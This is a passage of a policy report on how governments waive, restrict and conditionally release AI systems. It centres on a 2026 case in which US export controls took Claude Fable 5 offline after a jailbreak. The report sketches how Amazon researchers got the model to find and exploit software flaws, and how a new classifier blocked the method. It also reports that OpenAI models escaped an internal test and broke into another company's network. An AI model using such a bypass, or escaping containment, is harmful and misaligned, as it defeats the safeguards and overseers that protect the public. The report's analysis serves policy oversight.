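The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would create a similar scheme for federal rules. A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have a regulation waived or modified. The application would have to describe the possible harm to health, safety and consumers, and how the company would limit it. The agency responsible for the regulation would review the request, and if it didn't answer in time, it would be treated as having no objection. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total. The company would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours.

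The bill's reporting requirements are stronger than its rules for ending a waiver. It allows ten years, longer than Japan gave HeartSheet, and doesn't require the company to pass anything like a confirmatory trial to stay on the market. Supporters can reply that many old regulations were written without AI in mind, and that trying a product under a waiver is a good way to learn which of them are still useful. That argument is convincing for a rule that requires a paper form, but weaker for one that requires evidence of safety, because the waiver would replace that evidence with incident reports.

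Sandboxes of this kind offer little to the developer of a frontier model, because there is usually no rule to waive until someone uses the model for regulated work, such as medicine or lending.

### Waivers inside the US government

The federal government's rules for its own use of AI also allow waivers. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21. It requires agencies to take minimum precautions with "high-impact" AI (roughly, systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety). The precautions include testing before use, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

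An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these precautions for a particular system. The officer must assess the system's risks in its setting and find in writing that the precaution would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Suppose an overwhelmed veterans' hospital wants to use Lantern before testing it locally. The officer could waive the test on the ground that more patients would be harmed during the wait.

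That is a sensible argument if the officer has evidence for it. But the other ground, an obstacle to critical operations, requires no finding that people will be safer. The officer also works for the agency that wants the system, whereas the FDA does not sell the drugs it approves. The memorandum relies on openness to limit the danger, requiring agencies to track their waivers, report them to OMB and publish summaries. A waiver has no fixed expiry date, but the officer can revoke it at any time.

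Agencies can also run pilots without meeting every precaution, provided the pilots are limited in size and duration. Participants should be able to opt in where possible, and the agency must still apply the precautions where practicable. A pilot is closer to a conditional release than the waiver is, because the permission comes with limits on use.

The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the usual review of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator, in cases of urgent military need. Without a waiver, senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces use them. Among other things, they check that the weapon's design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and that testing has been adequate.

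The waiver skips the review in which senior officials would have asked whether the weapon's testing was good enough, though the separate legal review still applies. Urgent need is a serious reason for this, since soldiers may die without a defence against a new kind of drone. But the directive does not say that the waiver ends when the urgency does, or that anyone must carry out the missed review later. By contrast, an emergency drug authorisation depends on a declaration that an official can end.

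### Powers that begin after release

The European Union relies heavily on monitoring once a high-risk system is on sale. Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider to have a plan for collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use. The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for this plan by February 2026, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk requirements begin. The EU argues that this lets providers design monitoring to suit their own organisations. But two makers of hiring tools may count different things, and then an authority cannot tell which tool treats applicants worse.

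Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. These include deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authorities. The authority must take appropriate measures within 7 days.

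These deadlines are tight, but they start only when the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant will usually just receive a refusal, and nobody would know there was an incident to report.

Separate rules allow developers to release general-purpose models in the EU without prior approval, but developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request documents and additional information. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the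 evaluation.

Article 93 then allows the Commission to "request" that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although this is called a request, a developer that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a fine takes time, and Article 93 does not give the Commission the power to turn a model off directly.

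Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, a request that the developer withdraw the model only has to meet the general test of being necessary and appropriate. A developer would probably argue in court that withdrawal, as the more drastic step, needs at least as much evidence.

Article 93 also contains the closest thing in EU law to a conditional release for a frontier model. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. For example, a company might promise to block certain biology questions and report monthly on attempts to get around the block. The model would then stay on sale on those terms. But this happens only after launch, and the Article does not require an expiry date.

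The Omnibus gave the AI Office a similar power over the systems that developers build on their own models, with clearer rules for reopening a case. The Office can reopen one if the facts change materially, the company breaks its promises or the information it provided was misleading. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Article 93 would be better with the same reopening rules for models, since a new jailbreak is the sort of changed fact that should reopen a settlement.

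### Could older American statutes do the job?

The United States has no equivalent of Article 93 for frontier models, and Executive Order 14409 sets up only a voluntary framework. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) looked for laws that could support government licensing of such models and concluded that no combination would provide a complete system without new legislation. A provisional scheme is less ambitious than full licensing, so some of these laws could supply parts of one.

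The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, could be used for the monitoring. Section 705 lets the government demand information by regulation or subpoena. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI appears to have relied on it to make developers report red-teaming results and how they protected their models. Critics objected that the Act is about production rather than restriction. Bullock and colleagues thought this objection was legally doubtful, but noted that officials had mostly used section 705 to survey particular industries. The Commerce Department had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

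Other parts of the Defense Production Act could help with staged release. The president can give certain contracts priority, which might put a new model in the hands of people defending hospitals and power stations before ordinary customers. The president can also approve voluntary agreements between companies and protect them from antitrust law, so rival developers could agree on common terms for early access. A company could still refuse to join. Another weakness is that Congress renews the Act for limited periods, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025.

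The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions during a declared national emergency. The president could use it to stop a developer from serving particular foreign customers, and sanctions often come with licences that allow specified dealings on conditions. But the threat must come largely from abroad, and the powers apply to dealings in which foreigners have an interest, so they are poorly suited to an American company releasing a model to Americans. The law also restricts the president's power over trade in information, which a developer could cite in a court challenge. Each declared emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

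In a national emergency, Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the government to seize or shut down electronic devices, which might include the servers that run a model. Closing a data centre would also cut off every other service running there, and the law has no obvious way to allow a model back into use under conditions. Bullock and colleagues thought the government was unlikely to use the power this way. They considered export controls a more likely tool, since those already require licences for some software and data.

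The government's power to set conditions in its contracts is less drastic and might be more useful in ordinary cases. An agency buying a model could require a minimum test result, limits on use, monthly incident reports and an end date. These are the four parts of a provisional release, and the agency can require them without an emergency. The conditions would bind only companies that want the government's business, but that includes most of the large developers.

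The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer tells customers that it will monitor a new model and withdraw it under stated circumstances, then quietly does neither, the commission could treat the promise as deceptive. That would partly answer the complaint that nobody outside the company can enforce the terms of a staged release, but it would also give developers a reason to avoid making such promises.

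None of these laws contains a standard for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release to the American public. The government could collect evidence under the Defense Production Act and restrict foreign access under emergency powers, but it would have to create its own test for when the evidence justified a restriction. A developer that failed the test could reasonably question whether Congress had authorised it.

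## What happened when Washington withdrew and restored Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department restricted the model using export controls, which normally govern goods and technology going abroad. The department imposed the controls in a private letter, and within hours the model was offline for every user worldwide. It returned on 1 July on terms that Anthropic and the department had negotiated privately.

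### Mythos Preview and the executive order

The case began with a much more cautious release of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic presented it in early April and said it would release it only in phases because of the cybersecurity risks. The Decoder reported that independent groups and companies confirmed some of those risks. Access ran through Project Glasswing, which Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* describes as a limited-access programme that gives trusted organisations Anthropic's strongest cyber models, mainly for defence. The first partners included big technology companies and banks, and on 2 June Anthropic said it had added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026). Up to this point, Anthropic chose the partners and set the pace of the release.

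President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the same day. It gives the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. PPC Land reported that Trump put off signing that draft after industry objected.

The order gave federal agencies until 1 August to build a classified test of AI models' cyberattack abilities, with a voluntary framework around it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides which models score high enough to count as covered frontier models. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access, and then work with officials to choose which trusted partners get the model next.

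The 30 days come before release to those partners, and the White House set no interval between that release and release to the general public. The section on frontier models doesn't mention monitoring after release, so a company could follow the whole procedure without having to give the government any information after launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the scheme could miss risks if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short.

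The order's clause disclaiming any licensing requirement applies only to the section that sets up the framework. Agencies kept their existing powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### Three days on sale

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and Mythos 5 has fewer. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended on its safeguards, because a jailbreak that defeated them completely would give the public something close to Mythos 5.

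Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks, so it kept customers' data for 30 days to help it detect and study them. According to The Decoder, The Information reported that officials raised no objections when the company announced the planned release. The framework under the executive order did not exist yet, so officials had no agreed standard to apply.

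At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter barred the company from giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world, without an individual licence from his department. The requirement applied "until further notice". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

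The restriction allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, and it took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The NSA, which had been working with the latest version of Mythos, also lost access.

Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could cut users off within hours, but it could not identify the ones the letter named. A developer has to build checks on nationality, profession or employer in advance. Without them, even a narrow order can lead to a complete withdrawal.

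The administration may have asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily before issuing the directive. Politico reported such a request, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The administration held that the company had failed to respond seriously to concerns raised by Amazon, a business partner. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding.

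### Export law as a release rule

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for exports that would not otherwise need one. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* treats the breadth of this order as unprecedented, although this kind of letter is familiar.

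The department cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule on exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

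Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave the second ground some factual basis. But the rule concerns particular countries, and the letter covered every foreign person. The firm also knew of no earlier case in which the department had treated access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, its officials had said that letting someone use software remotely, without giving them the underlying code or technology, was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it went beyond what the law allows.

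Export law also differs from a rule about safe release because it is meant to keep products from foreigners who shouldn't have them. Under the letter, Anthropic could have kept serving Fable to an American criminal if it had been able to prove he was American.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that no interagency review had taken place because is-informed letters do not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. He said that sort of assessment was the work of the Center for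 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models in another part of the Commerce Department.

Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic lay behind the directive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the two were still in court. No published evidence shows that this dispute caused the directive, but the letter gave no reasons, so the department has little with which to answer the suspicion. By contrast, when the FDA revoked its authorisation of hydroxychloroquine, it attached a memorandum setting out the data.

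### The evidence about the jailbreak

Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the problem was small. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to word requests that got past Fable's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its first statement, Anthropic had called the flaws it was shown minor and already known. It said the method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

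Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than Fable. Outside security experts gave some support to the claim that Fable's abilities here were not unusual. They signed an open letter arguing that the Mythos models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

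If Anthropic's results are right, an attacker gained nothing from these particular answers that a weaker model would not have provided. The results don't show how well the same wording would have worked on harder targets. Wording that gets past a safety classifier when the flaw is easy to find might also get past it when only a Mythos-class model could find the flaw. Anthropic maintains that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. An independent tester could check this by trying the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't, but Anthropic's announcement describes no such test.

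Anthropic says its classifiers block far more than they need to. Besides clearly dangerous and ambiguous requests, they stop some that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. It had made that margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. In its view, every jailbreak of Fable reported by the end of June had reached only the margin or slightly beyond it. On this account, the safeguards had partly failed in roughly the way Anthropic predicted at launch. The government apparently saw the same finding as a sign that they might fail more seriously, and without an agreed standard neither side could show that the other was wrong. Anthropic has since started drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

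Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it reports blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is told and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

That figure is less reassuring if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic answers that when a request isn't blocked, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. A hundred blocked requests from one account should also be easy to notice. The bigger limitation is that Anthropic built the classifier to recognise this technique, so its success rate is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were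 "extraordinarily strong", but that judgement also comes from Anthropic's announcement.

The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Such false alarms can hurt the people the safeguards are meant to protect. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's network. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office, that company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models' refusals got in the way.

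### The two letters that let the models back

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again to say he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for certain trusted partners. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the around 100 organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign staff, but Fable stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

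Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. That order is understandable because its partners were known organisations that defend critical infrastructure, whereas Fable's users could be anyone. Checking the users of Mythos 5 provided much of the protection that classifiers have to provide for Fable.

Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, reported three commitments from his letter. Anthropic had agreed to:

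- detect and address security risks in the models proactively;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- inform the government of any malicious activity.

The department kept the right to reconsider and reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Fable became available worldwide on 1 July. A set of US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

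The table sets the three letters against the four parts of a provisional release.

| Part | Directive of 12 June | Clearance of 26 June (Mythos 5) | Return of 30 June (both models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of evidence | None given | Lutnick's finding of "appropriate safeguards" | A new evaluation of the risk of diversion, with no published pass mark |
| Limits on use | No foreign person without a licence | Listed organisations only | None from the department; Anthropic's own safeguards and partner list |
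| Monitoring and reporting | None | Joint work on protocols and standards | Detect and address risks; report malicious activity |
| How it ends | "Until further notice" | The list can change at any time | No end date; the department can reimpose the licence requirement |

The 30 June terms include a monitoring duty and a threat of withdrawal, but they lack most of what makes a medical approval provisional. Nobody outside the talks can tell which test result would have kept Fable offline, or whether blocking one technique 95% of the time, rather than 99%, would have been enough. The reported terms also don't define malicious activity or set a deadline for reporting it to the government. In the EU, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure caused by a high-risk system.

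The terms also don't require Anthropic to deliver confirmatory evidence, so it has no way to earn full approval. Its commitments are ongoing and can never be completed. An expiry date would have forced Anthropic and the government to review the evidence after, say, six months. By then Anthropic would know how often the new classifier had misfired, and the government would know what the malicious activity reports had contained.

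Makena's approval had no expiry date, which helped its owner keep selling the drug after its trial failed. Fable's terms are also open-ended, but they mostly help the government, because the Commerce Department removed the model in one evening without a hearing.

In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help them test, share new safeguards so officials could check them independently, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this would supply the independent evidence that was missing in June. The promises cover testing before release more fully than monitoring after it, and neither the announcement nor the reported letter gives dates for them.

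Five senators wrote to the administration on 3 August asking for, among other things, published criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions, and a way for companies to appeal. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a fixable weakness or an unacceptable capability. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI.

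### GPT-5.6 and approval by request

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to release the model only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model in advance.

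OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, it released the three versions of GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Officials were to approve each customer, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped for a broader release a couple of weeks later. The Information reported that Lutnick had phoned Altman to warn against going ahead without approval from more agencies, even though OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials.

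OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step and wrote that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". It complained that the process kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

OpenAI's staged start for GPT-5.6 probably did less damage than withdrawing a model that people already relied on, because customers could keep using the previous version and didn't have to rebuild software at short notice. But it left even less of a legal record than Anthropic's case. Lutnick's June letter was an order with stated legal grounds, so a customer could challenge it in court. Because OpenAI had agreed to a request, there was no order to challenge, and customers waiting for GPT-5.6 could only complain about OpenAI's decision.

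### The framework nobody could photograph

The framework that the executive order called for was supposed to replace these improvised arrangements. On 3 August a White House official said "the voluntary framework" had been completed on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It showed the document to companies at a meeting but did not let them scan or photograph it. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling".

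Outsiders know about the framework from people who were briefed on it and spoke anonymously. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, a covered frontier model must be closed-source and state of the art, and must pose national security risks. "State of the art" has no clear definition. Companies may submit such models for review on agreed security terms. Axios' sources also described an exemption for open models, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy. The document reportedly says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once they are released (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

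There are practical reasons for the exemption. Open models still trail the best American ones, according to Dahlkamp and colleagues. Many come from Chinese companies that would have no reason to volunteer, and nobody can recall a downloaded model. But review before release is also more valuable for open models than for hosted ones, because it is the only chance to stop a dangerous one. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the Fable case. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce everything in the Amazon report that had led to the directive, yet the framework does not cover the Kimi series.

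The framework also lacks a process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. The July break-in by OpenAI's models was such an incident. A review that starts when a company offers a finished model to the government would begin too late to catch it.

Officials still describe cooperation as voluntary, and the executive order supports that description. But when Kessler was asked in testimony what would make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's path. A developer can legally decline the review, but after June it has to consider that its model might be taken offline three days after launch. That risk may well get the government the access it wants,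 but developers can't learn from it what a model must do to pass.

### The White House Accord

At the end of September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on what the administration calls super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

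The accord had no firm timetable until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. CNA (2026) reported the dates from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies are also to announce by then a process for internal controls, which should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have an independent committee of the board meet by the same date to review compliance.

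These controls address a different danger from the one in the Fable case. Amazon's researchers had shown that a person could use prompts to get a model to do something its developer had tried to block. The accord focuses more on models that get into systems without anyone asking them to, as OpenAI's did in July. An outside auditor could help, because the first sign of such behaviour is likely to be in a company's own logs, which neither the public nor the government would see.

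Under the accord, the companies still choose and pay the auditor, write the minimum standards and appoint the committee. It is also hard to audit for "unexpected" behavior unless a company first writes down what it expects its models to do. The deadlines make this harder, since an auditor hired by the end of December could start work a month before the standards are due.

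## What has been proposed for frontier models?

Since June 2026, members of Congress have drafted several bills on releasing frontier models, and Anthropic has drafted one of its own. None creates a true provisional tier, which would let a developer launch on less evidence, require a confirmatory study afterward, and end the permission on a set date. One bill would have the NSA review a model before launch but let the developer launch if the review ran late. Most of the others leave the launch decision to the developer and give officials or a judge a way to intervene.

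The table compares the main proposals. The terms of the Senate and Anthropic drafts come from press reports.

| Proposal | What triggers scrutiny | Who decides | If a review is unfinished | Monitoring | How a release can be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | First release or substantial modification of a covered model | The NSA reviews and recommends | The developer may deploy once the deadline passes | None reported | The developer must generally act on the recommendations first |
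| FRONTIER Act | Launch of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The developer decides on launch, the commerce secretary on suspension | Launch does not wait for a review | Incident reports within 72 hours; outside assessments for the largest developers | A suspension of up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders |
| Senate draft | The most advanced capabilities | The government, with a challenge in federal court | No rule reported | Still under negotiation in September | The government blocks the release |
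| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | No rule reported | Periodic outside evaluations | A court order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A system that officials think could cause catastrophic harm | The Department of Homeland Security | No rule reported | None reported | A shutdown order |

None of these proposals had become law by mid-November 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was referred to two House committees the same day. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one cosponsor wanted a committee vote in September, with new language on containment after the July break-in by OpenAI's models. By 17 September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and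 thought a combined package could reach the House floor in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Members will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### How a late review releases a model

The American AI Security Act comes closest to requiring approval before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would also receive information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. It would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

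The NSA would have 30 days to complete its review, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it anyway if the government doesn't finish the review in time.

Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March and the NSA takes the extension, which moves its deadline to 30 April. By then the agency has finished the cyber tests but is only halfway through the biological ones. The developer can launch to everyone on 1 May, with no recommendations to carry out.

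This looks a little like a conditional release in that the model reaches users on less evidence than the bill normally requires, but nobody has judged that evidence sufficient or limited the model's use to account for what is missing. Neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5 mentions a duty to monitor a model released this way or a duty on the NSA to finish the tests. If the bill contains neither duty, the developer gets a full release because the review was slow.

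Developers have good reason to want a rule like this. Without one, an understaffed agency could hold back a model indefinitely by doing nothing, and even a six-month wait would use up much of a model's short commercial life. A firm deadline also pushes the government to hire enough testers.

Reviews of models with new abilities are the most likely to run late, because testers have to invent new tests for them. The developer can also affect the pace, because it gives testers access and answers their questions. A bill could address this by pausing the deadline while the NSA waits for information.

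The workload could be heavy too. If six developers each release or substantially modify a model every two months, there would be 36 reviews a year. About three would be under way at any time if each takes 30 days, and about six if each takes 60. This might be manageable, but one difficult model could delay the other reviews, and several models might then become releasable by default at about the same time.

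Other regulators let applicants proceed if they get no answer by a deadline, but usually with something smaller than a full launch. A drug company may begin testing a new drug on consenting patients 30 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objects, but it still can't sell the drug. Article 60 of the EU's AI Act also lets a test begin if the authority doesn't answer, but the test has a time limit and the developer must report serious incidents. Gottheimer's bill would be safer if a missed deadline allowed only a limited launch of this kind.

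### What the FRONTIER Act asks of developers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the sponsors' print of 22 July, doesn't require developers to get permission before launching a frontier model, which it defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before or at launch, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it, and the results of any assessments of catastrophic risk. The developer needs a new report after a substantial modification, which can include releasing the model's weights. The bill forbids knowingly false statements in these reports but doesn't set a result that a model must achieve, so it has no standard of evidence that could be lowered for a provisional release.

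One provision resembles a licence. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over the past three years may not develop or deploy a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer also pays a fee. The statement only has to give names, addresses, owners and contact details, so the government learns who is responsible for the model but not whether it is safe.

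The bill also makes a small allowance for staged release. A developer that gives a model to partners in confidence for security reasons can delay publishing its report if it sends the report to the government. Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to selected partners might have qualified. The delay ends when the developer first deploys the model without those confidentiality terms. Officials would therefore have the report before the public had the model, but the developer would not need their approval for the wider launch.

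The monitoring requirements are much more detailed. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. Such incidents include theft of the model's weights, loss of control over the model, and some cases of the model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it. Large developers must also summarise the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another schedule the department accepts. These summaries could reveal dangers like the July break-in, which happened before any launch.

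The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a private assessor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The assessor would examine the developer's safety plans, monitoring and safeguards at least every six months, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time. If new information overturned an earlier finding that the risks were acceptable, the assessor would have seven days to report it. That deadline would be suitable for reporting a newly discovered serious jailbreak.

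An assessor chosen by the developer might be too lenient. To prevent this, the bill would require conflict-of-interest rules, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to be too risky. The assessor would keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. However, injured people could sue the assessor only for wilful misconduct.

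Developers may also be able to ignore the assessor's advice. After a report, a developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommendations, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill penalizes a developer for failing to respond but doesn't directly require it to carry out each recommendation, although later regulations could specify when it must.

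Assessors would judge whether a developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA weighs benefits and risks in a similar way, but for a stated disease and group of patients. Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring $20 billion of benefits and estimates a 1% chance that it causes a single $1 billion disaster. The expected loss is only $10 million, so the model passes easily. The result could be very different for an attack that might kill a million people, but nobody has good data on how likely that is, and two honest assessors' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

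None of this would start quickly. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers have a year to hire an assessor once one with spare capacity has a licence. If officials took the full 180 days and licensed such an assessor the next day, developers could wait until about 18 months after the bill became law to hire one, and several models could be released and replaced in that time.

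### Suspensions that expire

The expiry dates in the FRONTIER Act apply to the government's power to suspend a model. Section 8 lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

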